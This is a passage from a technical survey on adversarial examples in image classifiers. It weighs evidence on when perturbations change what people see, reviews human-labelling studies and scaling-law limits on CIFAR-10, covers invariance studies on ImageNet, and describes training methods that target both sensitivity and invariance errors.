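Tramèr and colleagues present their explanation as the mirror image of an influential account of sensitivity errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that small perturbations cause errors because networks rely on patterns that do predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input x. The weak features in the artificial task are useful but not robust. When d is 10,000, each averages 0.01 in the direction of the label, and a change of 0.1 turns that into −0.09.

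Whether a feature counts as robust depends only on which changes are permitted, even if some of them alter the true class, so an overly robust feature counts as robust when the budget is large enough. The definition also allows any function of the image to be a feature, including a network's output. The certified digit model's output predicts the label, and provably continues to do so under changes of 0.4 on most test digits, so MNIST has at least one overly robust feature. It is still unknown which properties of the digits this output depends on.

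The evidence for fragile features is more direct. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training photograph, perturbed it slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs when the chosen classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training. When all photographs from a class were given the same wrong label, so that relying on their visible content would lead to wrong answers, accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

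*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images, where models trained only on nonrobust features perform well above chance.

This shows that fragile features exist and that attacks can exploit them, but not that every attack does, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the share of attacks that exploit fragile features in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after each attack. A score of 1 means the output changed as much as it would between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the output hardly changed, which suggests that the attack exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

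For a standard network on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at a budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

Two checks support this reading of the score. Networks trained on perturbations designed not to affect the copies did no better than guessing on ordinary photographs (7.8% and 11.3%), so those perturbations seem to contain no predictive pattern. The random crops, flips and colour changes used in ordinary training also restored the original label for about 86% of images with these perturbations, compared with under 5% of images from a standard attack.

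The score is still an indirect measure, because it would also be low if the attacked network had learned a real feature that the copies missed. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two types of attack, so the exact percentages depend on where we set the boundary. But the trend with attack budget is steep enough that moving the boundary wouldn't remove it. Fragile features account for nearly all successful attacks on the standard network at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and for a much smaller share of the weakest ones.

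## CIFAR-10: when larger perturbations change what people see

With a large enough perturbation budget, an attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph can alter the features that people rely on as well as the patterns that networks share, and the picture may start to look like something else. A search for sensitivity errors then produces images whose true class has changed.

### How one kind of error gives way to the other

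Suppose an attack gradually turns a photograph of a frog into one of a bird, and people see a frog until the largest pixel change reaches 20/255. A fragile network switches its prediction to "bird" at 6/255, so it makes a sensitivity error between 6/255 and 20/255 and is correct from then on. A more stable network switches only at 30/255. It makes no sensitivity error along this path, but it still predicts "frog" between 20/255 and 30/255, which is an invariance error.

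A benchmark that used the picture at 25/255 would count the fragile network as wrong and the stable one as right, even though the picture now shows a bird.

The label-changing distance ε*(x) varies from image to image, so no single budget separates sensitivity errors from changes of class. Over a wide range of budgets, the same attack produces both, and robust accuracy doesn't distinguish them. As a made-up example, suppose an attacker could change the class of 5% of test images within 8/255, 20% within 16/255 and 60% within 32/255. A model that always agreed with people would then have a robust accuracy of 95%, 80% and 40% at those budgets. Any model that scored higher would have to be wrong about some of the altered images.

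The mixture also depends on the network under attack. Faint noise is enough to change an undefended network's prediction, so the frog usually still looks like a frog, even if the budget was large enough to make it look like a bird. Most such noise doesn't change a robust network's prediction, so a successful attack has to make the image look more like another class.

### Evidence from 32/255 down to 16/255

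Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write ℓ∞ budgets for photographs as fractions of 255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is about 3% of the full range. A budget of 16/255 is about 6%, 25/255 about 10% and 32/255 about 13%, all far below the 30% and 40% that researchers allow on MNIST.

A perturbation of 32/255 can apparently change the class of many photographs. Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at 4/255 and then attacked it at 0.125, or about 32/255. The altered photographs often looked like examples of another class, whereas the same attack on a standard network produced noisy versions of the originals. Blending an original with its altered version in varying proportions gave a plausible sequence of pictures from one class to the other, and an equal blend is only 16/255 from the original.

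Tsipras and colleagues remark that perturbations of this size can change an image's true class, which would make it impossible to train against them. They judged this by looking at the images themselves and did not test it on other people. Other researchers have tried to train at 32/255 anyway, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect the resulting models are already too invariant.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested how people label CIFAR-10 photographs altered within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, or about 25/255. They made two altered versions of each of 100 photographs by attacking an adversarially trained network. After every step of the attack, they used a standard measure of visual similarity to make one version look more like the original and the other look less like it. Separate groups of people, 99 in all,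 then labelled the originals or one of the altered sets. Each person assigned 25 images to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers ran similar studies on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 distance of 6, and on MNIST, with a small number of changed pixels. A member of the team edited the misleading MNIST digits by hand.

| Images and distance | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on attacks meant to look similar | Accuracy on attacks meant to mislead people | Confidence on the misleading images |
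|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% | 2.97 |
| MNIST, about 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% | 4.19 |

Tramèr and colleagues cite the ℓ∞ result as proof that noise of 25/255 can reliably fool people. The noise did keep most people from giving the original label, but this doesn't show that the photographs had acquired a new class. On the misleading digits, people were nearly always wrong and still confident, so they were probably reading a different digit, whereas on the photographs their confidence dropped by about 1.4 points. They had to choose one of ten classes even if they saw nothing recognisable, so many of these images may belong to no class (⊥).

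The 36% also comes from images that the researchers deliberately made to look different. A standard attack isn't designed to increase or decrease visual similarity, so people's accuracy on its images would probably fall between 36% and 79%.

Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each image, which would account for the variation in ε*(x). But they point out that this needs an automatic way to choose the thresholds, since otherwise people may have to check every image.

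The evidence at 16/255 is weaker and concerns ImageNet. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) overlaid photographs with computer-generated patterns of the kind film studios use for natural-looking textures. In their opening example, a network labels a tabby cat overlaid with such a pattern "shower curtain". Tramèr and colleagues go further and say that a 16/255 perturbation can make a cat look like a shower curtain print. If so, the network's answer would be defensible, because "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class.

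This seems doubtful as a general account of the attack. Co and colleagues treated the answer as an error and did not ask people what they saw. The network's output was split, with a probability of 0.236 for "shower curtain" and a combined 0.354 for three kinds of cat. If a pattern made photographs look like curtains, we would expect it to push many different photographs towards the same label. A few patterns did this, including one that accounted for 37.8% of one network's errors by making it answer "window screen". But for about 80% of the patterns in the family that fooled networks most often, no single wrong label applied to more than 10% of the images.

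### A predicted ceiling at 8/255

The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is half as large, and for years researchers treated it as safe. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues began to question this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They asked why robust accuracy at this budget was still barely above 70%, when the best networks classify nearly all unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

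They first tested whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts performance from the resources used. For training images as good as real ones, their main formula for the loss is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the 0.48 remains. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

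accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

With a loss of 0.48, this gives 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formula to choose a better balance between network size and data. Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images. Its accuracy was 93.68% on unaltered photographs and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The AutoAttack score was about 3 points above the previous record. They estimate that matching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

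The plateau is a long extrapolation. For the largest network used in the fit, trained on 100 million of the best synthetic images available, the full formula gives a loss of about 0.73 and an accuracy of 71%. The plateau depends on the straight line relating loss to accuracy holding down to a loss of 0.48. The line can't hold indefinitely, because it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss. An alternative formula in the same paper has a remaining loss of 0.52, which would put the plateau at about 87%. With one of the better sets of synthetic images instead of perfect ones, the main formula puts the plateau at about 84%.

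The scaling law from Bartoldson and colleagues predicts where one training method would level off, but it doesn't limit what every possible network could score. They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, and expect a ceiling if some attacked images no longer show their original class. But a network could pass that ceiling by keeping the original label regardless of what the picture shows, as highly robust MNIST networks do on redrawn digits. The training data wouldn't prevent this, since the smallest gap Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is more than three times what complete robustness at 8/255 requires.

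### The images that fooled the best network

To find out whether changed images could explain the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled all the attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images, also labelled the attacked images.

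The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants gave it the original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 (7.3% of the whole test set) were invalid.

The figure of about 10% is instead the average person's estimated error over all 10,000 attacked images. The network misclassified 2,629 of these, and each person gave the original label to about 64% of those on average. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 correctly, since the network had done so. This gives an average accuracy of 90.46%, or an error of about 9.5%. GPT-4 gave the original label to only 44% of those 2,629 images, for an overall accuracy of 85.31% under the same assumption.

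They describe 39% of the invalid images as "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack seems to have added features of birds, deer or dogs to some of these photographs. Most of the other invalid images show nothing clear. The table compares the answers that the benchmark counts as correct with those of a hypothetical model that classifies images as people do.

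| Attacked images | Number | Answer of a model that sees what people see | Benchmark's verdict on that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested network kept the original label | 7,371 | The original class (assumed) | Success |
| The network failed, but the original class is still visible | 1,902 | The original class | Success |
| Deceptive | About 280 | The new class | Failure |
| Otherwise invalid | About 440 | No clear answer | Failure, unless it happens to guess the original label |

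None of the 727 invalid images is an invariance-based adversarial example for this network, because the network changed its original answer on all of them. On the deceptive images, its new answers matched what people saw, but the benchmark counted them as errors. Counting them as correct would raise the network's score from 73.7% to about 76.5%. A more stable network that kept the original label on the deceptive images would score higher on the benchmark by making invariance errors. Keeping the original label on the other invalid images would mostly not be an invariance error, since those images show no clear class.

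### How reliable the estimate is

Three people from one research team are a very small sample, although they labelled many images. They also knew CIFAR-10 well and knew that the images had been altered. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognise even before an attack.

This matters because the 2,629 images are not typical. The network classified 93.68% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so it had already misclassified 632 before the attack, and these presumably make up nearly a quarter of the 2,629. People found some of the originals difficult too. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If they mean percentage points, people labelled about 89% of the originals correctly and got nearly 300 wrong. The attack would then account for only about 6.6 points of the 9.5% error.

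Other choices could make the estimate too low. One confident person was enough to make an image valid, even if the other two people confidently saw something else. A majority rule would probably find more changes of class. Nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images on which the network kept the original label, so the study could not detect whether any of them had come to show something else and were therefore invariance-based examples. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe 90.46% as an upper bound on average human performance.

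They also find it telling that the scaling law and the human study both give about 90%. This agreement is weak support, because the scaling-law figure could easily have been 87%, and the human figure would be nearly 93% if we counted only invalid images. The study does show that an attack within 8/255 sometimes removes the original class or replaces it with another. For this network, that plausibly happens to between 5% and 10% of test images, but the share with a clear new class may be closer to 3%.

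### Why attacks on robust networks sway people

The estimate applies to attacks on one unusually robust network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) showed, with larger photographs, that attacks on ordinary networks affect people much less. The study used ImageNet pictures of nine kinds of animal and ℓ2 perturbations of up to 30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 30 is like changing every value by about 20/255. People recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories.

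Perturbations designed to fool a standard network barely affected people's answers. When the researchers targeted a network they had adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the largest perturbations moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. When they tried to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the intended animal within the same budget had no such effect.

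The 60% figure is better evidence of a change of class than anything in the CIFAR-10 studies, because people who just found the picture confusing would rarely pick the intended animal. Longer viewing doesn't seem to undo the effect, since times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds gave similar results. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) had earlier misled people with attacks on ordinary networks, but Bartoldson and colleagues explain that the effect generally disappeared when people had enough time to look. The CIFAR-10 participants in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues worked at their own pace and still made mistakes.

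Even robust networks change their answers at smaller perturbations than people do. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network, trained in the same way as the attacked one. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the second network's. Many perturbations between those two sizes therefore cause ordinary sensitivity errors, as with the fragile network and the frog.

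If future networks resist more of the meaningless perturbations, a larger share of the successful attacks on them will probably change the picture in meaningful ways. But the trend is not completely regular. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on a network trained with a budget of 3 affected people more than attacks on networks trained with a budget of 1 or 10.

### Removing the invalid images

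Bartoldson and colleagues propose that benchmarks exclude the images that an attack can make invalid. Removing these 727 images leaves 9,273 test images, on which their network scores 79.49% and average human accuracy is at most 96.46%. This makes the comparison between the network and humans fairer, and it stops the benchmark from rewarding models for keeping the original label on the excluded images.

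But the list depends on which network the researchers attacked. AutoAttack may make a photograph unrecognisable when it targets this network but not when it targets another. A fixed list would then exclude fair tests of the other network and miss photographs that become invalid only in attacks on it. This network also got all 727 images wrong, so removing them was bound to raise its score. It would be more reliable to have people check the images again for each network, which is slow, or to use an attack that can only produce valid images. Bartoldson and colleagues call for research on such attacks.

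The 727 images also show when a high score on the existing benchmark is suspect. Each has a perturbed version within 8/255 for which the participants rejected the original label. By the same overlap argument as for the certified digit model, any network with a true robust accuracy above 92.7% must keep the original label on at least one of these perturbed versions. A network above about 97.2% must do so on at least one of the deceptive images, which would be an invariance error by most participants' judgement. The 2024 record was far below both figures.

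Invalid images could also affect training well before networks reach such scores. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse altered by the weaker attack they used in training. People could take the result for either a horse or a dog, but adversarial training would still treat "horse" as the only right answer. The researchers suggest removing such images from training too, although they give only this example and did not measure how common the problem is.

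## ImageNet networks: whether robust training makes them more or less invariant

On handwritten digits, training with a larger perturbation budget made networks agree less often with people about redrawn images. The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. One group found that adversarial training can make a network more invariant, while others found that it brings a network's invariances closer to those of people. Most of these experiments use the 2018 definition of invariance-based examples, which sets no perturbation budget.

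### From a goose to a terrier at constant confidence

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, wanted an attack that would work on ordinary networks and not only on invertible ones. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source photograph, such as a goose, and moves towards a target photograph of something else, such as a Scottish terrier. Along the way it keeps the network's confidence in "goose" (the probability it gives that class) nearly constant. A level set is the set of all images with the same confidence. The algorithm repeats these steps:

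1. Subtract the current image from the terrier photograph. The difference, Δ, is the direct route to the terrier.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss for the label "goose". Confidence in "goose" falls fastest in this direction.
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − (g·Δ/‖g‖²)g.
4. Move 1% of the way along what remains.
5. Add a small correction, at most 0.002 per pixel value, in the direction that raises confidence in "goose".
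6. Stop if confidence has dropped more than 0.2 below its starting value. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

Suppose an image had only two pixels, with Δ = (3, 4) and g = (0, 2). Then g·Δ = 8 and ‖g‖² = 4, so step 3 subtracts 2g = (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0). The first pixel can still change, but the second stays the same. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, so removing one direction still leaves 150,527.

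The correction in step 5 matters because the level set is curved, so even a short step at right angles to the gradient drifts off it. In a test on 500 photographs, the final images typically differed from their targets by 0.008 per pixel value with the correction and 0.093 without it.

For an ordinary network, holding the confidence constant hardly slows the algorithm's progress toward the target. After 100 steps, the typical difference from the target was 0.141. If each later step simply closed 1% of the remaining gap, the difference after 400 steps would be about 0.007 (0.141 × 0.99³⁰⁰), and the algorithm reached 0.008. The algorithm takes about a second per image on one graphics processor.

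### Straight lines and triangles

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the algorithm on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. They attacked ResNet-50 and DeiT-S (a small vision transformer), each in an ordinary version and a version adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The ℓ2 distances in the table follow from the root-mean-square differences they report.

| Network | Largest pixel difference from target | ℓ2 distance from target | Confidence at source | Average confidence on straight lines | Average confidence in triangles |
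|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.046 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.746 | 11 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.116 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.821 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image is the terrier photograph with a faint perturbation, and the network classifies it as a goose. Such images are unsurprising, because this is a familiar sensitivity error when the terrier photograph is the reference. It is an invariance error only when the goose is the reference.

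The straight lines are more surprising, because the network remains confident that any blend of the goose photograph and the final image shows a goose. Standard attacks don't produce such lines. Balasubramanian and colleagues used these attacks to make an ordinary ResNet-50 classify 1,000 photographs as a target class, then blended each altered photograph with a real one of that class. The network was confident in the target class at both ends, but its median confidence fell almost to zero in between.

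A linear classifier shows how the straight lines could arise. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the goose scores 5 while the terrier scores −5. Raising each terrier pixel that has a positive weight by about 0.0066, and lowering the others by the same amount, increases the score by 10. The altered terrier then scores 5, and so does every blend of it with the goose. Real networks aren't linear, but many are linear within each of a large number of small regions. If a line crosses n of these regions, there are typically about 150,528 − n directions in which changes don't affect the output in any of them.

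Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as star-like, with the source photograph at the centre and a limb reaching towards almost any other image. They infer that training a network to separate particular pairs of classes would not help much, because there are too many limbs to remove. The description fits only the part of the region that their algorithm explores. When they tested standard attacks, they found other images with the same label, but the network's confidence did not stay high along the straight line from the photograph to those images.

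To see how wide the region between the limbs is, they took triangles whose corners were the source photograph and two final images, and measured confidence at 66 evenly spaced blends of the three. With adversarial training, ResNet-50's average confidence in the source class rose from 0.56 to 0.83, although the adversarially trained network was less confident about the source photograph itself. This is their main evidence that adversarial training increases invariance.

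Part of that increase probably arises because the adversarially trained network's final images were further from their targets, which raises the score even for an ordinary network. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.70 when stopped after 200 steps and 0.61 after 300. At the distance the adversarially trained network reached, it would have averaged about 0.64, which still leaves a gap of nearly 0.2 between the two networks.

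For DeiT-S, the average instead fell from 0.68 to 0.59 with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version was also less confident about the source, and relative to that confidence the two versions are about equal. On CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained networks averaged between 0.79 and 0.89, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary one. The claim that adversarial training makes networks more invariant is therefore based mostly on one ResNet-50.

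It's also unclear how many of the triangle images the networks misclassify. People might see no single class in a blend of a goose, a terrier and a meerkat. If they named whichever photograph was strongest, "goose" would be the right label for a third of the triangle. Both versions of ResNet-50 give that label to more than a third, but nobody showed the blends to people.

The researchers also did not test what people see in the final images, relying instead on their own inspection and on similarity measures. One of these was LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in another network. The LPIPS distance from the target was 0.002 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.057 for the adversarially trained one, but 0.219 for the adversarially trained DeiT-S, whose images contain visible traces of the source. At an ℓ2 distance of 18, these traces could affect what people see. Gaziv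 and colleagues found that perturbations of up to 30 made with a robust network could change the animal people saw.

### Matching a hidden layer

Level Set Traversal holds a single number constant. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, set a much stricter condition. They tried to match the entire penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which a network computes its class scores. If R(x) is that list for image x, their search starts from a photograph x₁ and looks for the change δ that minimises

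‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂,

where x₂ is a photograph of something else.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result had almost the same representation as x₂ but still looked like x₁. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result looked like x₂ whichever photograph the search started from, even when the search started from random noise or x₂ belonged to a class missing from the training data.

An unconstrained search might miss images that look like x₁ but whose representations match that of x₂, so Engstrom and colleagues also required the altered image to stay within a fixed ℓ2 distance of x₁. The ordinary network's representation of the altered image could still get close to its representation of x₂. With the adversarially trained network, this was possible only when the permitted distance was far larger than 3, the limit used in its training. Even when the permitted distance was small, some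 features of x₂ appeared in the altered image.

This is good evidence that such pairs are harder to find for robust networks, but gradient descent can't prove that none exist. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, classifying 57.9% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one. The researchers themselves judged whether images "looked like" x₁ or x₂.

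### Asking people what the matched images show

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran the missing human test. They started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps so that the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a photograph. They kept the result only if the match was closer than any expected between random pairs of training images and the network gave the result and the photograph the same label. They made these images, which they call model metamers, from layers throughout each network.

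People recruited online saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. The images came from 400 source photographs. The 12 image experiments had 270 participants overall, with about 20 in most experiments. In an earlier laboratory pilot of the same task, people categorised 89% of natural photographs correctly.

For ten standard networks, human recognition fell steadily from layer to layer and was close to chance by the last ones. Neither training without labels nor training on images designed to reduce reliance on texture solved the problem. The pattern was similar for two speech-recognition networks, where people chose the middle word of a two-second clip from 793 options.

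In every vision network tested, adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, whereas training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Feather and colleagues also point out that giving people only 16 categories to choose from inflates the recognition scores, because they can often guess the category of a badly distorted picture.

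More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.73, but this mainly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers, chiefly in its middle layers. Adversarial training seems to make metamers more recognisable through something other than the robustness itself.

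Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that standard networks have invariances that other networks don't share, and that adversarial training removes some of them. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found that several other parts of the training procedure also make a network's invariances significantly more like those of people.

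Most of the unrecognisable metamers are not invariance-based examples in the strict sense, because the labelling oracle would reject them as ⊥ rather than give them a new class. Many look like noise, and people's wrong answers to the late-layer images followed no reliable pattern. If the images had acquired a new class, people would have tended to agree on it.

### Large changes that leave no recognisable class

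The images in Borji's 2026 study raise the same difficulty. The attack lowers the network's loss on the original label, which keeps the prediction correct. It pushes the image back out whenever a step brings it within a set ℓ2 distance of the original, but it does not steer the image towards another class.

The pilot with five people included a "cannot tell" button, which makes it possible to separate a new class from no class. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of answers for CIFAR-10 photographs:

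| Minimum ℓ2 distance | Original class | Another class | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 34 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

At 2.5 the network was usually right to keep the original label, since most people still saw the original object. At 12 and 16, most answers were "cannot tell", so these images fall outside the definition of Tramèr and colleagues, which requires a new class. Any strict invariance errors are most likely at 5 and 8, where about a quarter of the answers named another class, but the totals don't show whether people agreed on the new class for a given image.

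People did about as badly on random noise of equal size, and Borji had too few answers to distinguish the two conditions statistically. On ten ImageNet classes, the attack seemed to do more damage than noise. At the largest distance, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, recognised 33% of the attacked images and 61% of the noisy ones, while the attacked network remained fully confident.

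An image with no class would do less harm if the system could flag it as unlike its training data. Borji tested several out-of-distribution detectors, each set to raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Two that use only the network's output scores flagged none of the attacked images. A third, which measures how far an image's hidden-layer values lie from those of the training images (the Mahalanobis distance), flagged all of them when the network was a ResNet-18. But adding a small penalty for that distance to the attack reduced detection to 0%, while at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded. When the network was a vision transformer, the same detector flagged at most half of the images even without this penalty.

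Adversarial training made no difference to the attack. A CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy kept the original label on every attacked image, as did the undefended network. Adversarial training had taught the first network to keep a label under small perturbations, but not to drop it when the picture became unrecognisable.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies hold different things constant and search in different ways.

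| Study | What must stay the same | Where the search can go | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | Penultimate layer | Anywhere, or only near a photograph of something else | Matching images look alike; no close match near the other photograph |
| Feather and colleagues | Any chosen layer | Anywhere, starting from noise | More recognisable images, but not fully |
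| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Confidence in one class | Towards a photograph of another class | Images end further from the target; triangle results mixed |
| Borji | The predicted label | At least a set distance away | None |

Two images with the same penultimate-layer values must receive the same label, but a robust network could also represent a goose and an altered terrier quite differently and still label both "goose". The out-of-distribution test shows that this can happen, since the ResNet-18's hidden values changed enough to trigger the detector while its label stayed the same. The result of Engstrom and colleagues is compatible with that of Balasubramanian and colleagues because preserving one probability is much easier than preserving a whole layer.

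The two studies do agree that adversarial training increases how far a photograph has to be changed before a network treats it as something else. For ResNet-50, Level Set Traversal ended at an ℓ2 distance of about 3 from the terrier with the ordinary network and 11 with the adversarially trained one. We would expect this from training against sensitivity errors, and the larger change makes the altered image look less like a terrier.

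The main conflict is over the regions between photographs, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps its answer across more of the triangle. This resembles the digit models, which kept their original answers as one digit turned into another. But the ImageNet training budgets are small. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6, and most changes of that size leave the object in a photograph recognisable. The argument that training beyond the label-changing distance forces invariance errors therefore doesn't apply to most of these images. Any extra invariance would have to come from how the network generalises beyond its budget, as it did for digit models trained with budgets below 0.1. Settling the question for photographs would require training the same network with several budgets and asking people to label the images between one class and another.

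## Training methods that try to limit both errors

The most direct way to limit both errors is to train a model on both kinds of altered image, each with the label people would give it. Invariance-based examples need new labels, but adversarial training generates new images at every step, far more than people could label. Most methods therefore use the model itself in place of human labellers.

### Training on both kinds of digit

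Jacobsen and colleagues did not report how independence cross-entropy affects sensitivity errors, and data augmentation only narrowed the difference on redrawn digits. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter and colleagues measured both errors for the same MNIST networks. They made 500 altered digits with the redrawing algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues, asked ten people to label them, and gave each digit its most common label.

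They then used these digits in two ways. In sequential training, they trained a network normally or adversarially (with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3), then retrained it on the redrawn digits alone. In simultaneous training, every step combined 1,000 freshly perturbed digits, which kept their original labels, with the 500 redrawn ones.

In the table, sensitivity robustness is accuracy on 100 digits perturbed by at most 0.3. Invariance robustness is agreement with people on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew by hand.

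| Training | Clean accuracy | Sensitivity robustness | Invariance robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then redrawn digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Standard, then redrawn digits with algorithm labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
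| Adversarial, then redrawn digits with algorithm labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

Adversarial training lowered the network's invariance robustness by 22 points. Retraining on the redrawn digits recovered 9 of those points but lowered sensitivity robustness by 37, presumably because the second stage included no perturbed digits. Simultaneous training did better than this two-stage approach on both measures.

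No method beat the standard network's 80% on the hand-made digits. Even when Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard network on correctly labelled redrawn digits, its score fell to 77.9%. The redrawn digits seem to undo part of the damage from adversarial training without making a network more responsive than it was to begin with. The two kinds of training unavoidably conflict on digits redrawn within 0.3 of their originals, because each gives those digits a different label.

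Which network is best depends on the mix of attacks. If a share ψ of them are invariance-based, Rauter and colleagues define combined robustness as

ψ × invariance robustness + (1 − ψ) × sensitivity robustness.

Simultaneous training scores highest when ψ is between 0.430 and 0.898. With equal shares, it scores 75.0% and ordinary adversarial training scores 73.4%, but this difference means little with only 100 test images of each kind. Sampling error alone is about nine points either way for a score near 70%. Several of the reported scores are also not whole percentages, which a single test on 100 images can't produce, and the paper doesn't explain why.

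The results also fluctuated during training. After 923 steps, the simultaneously trained network reached 87% sensitivity robustness and 76% invariance robustness, which would be a clear improvement over adversarial training. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping training early to get such results. But if they chose this step by its test scores, those scores are probably too high, and a fair estimate would need a separate set of images.

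The invariance scores also make the networks look better than they are. The 100 hand-made digits appear to be the two sets of 50 with budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, in which people saw a new digit 26% and 88% of the time, respectively. If so, only about 57 of the 100 changed class, and a network that never changed its answer could agree with people on as many as 43. Compared with that baseline, the adversarially trained network's 57.9% is a modest result.

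### What went wrong with the algorithm's labels

The last two rows of the table give the results when Rauter and colleagues used labels from the redrawing algorithm instead of human ones. They describe the algorithm's label as "the label of the starting input". Read literally, this is the digit's class before the redrawing, so retraining would teach the network to ignore the new strokes.

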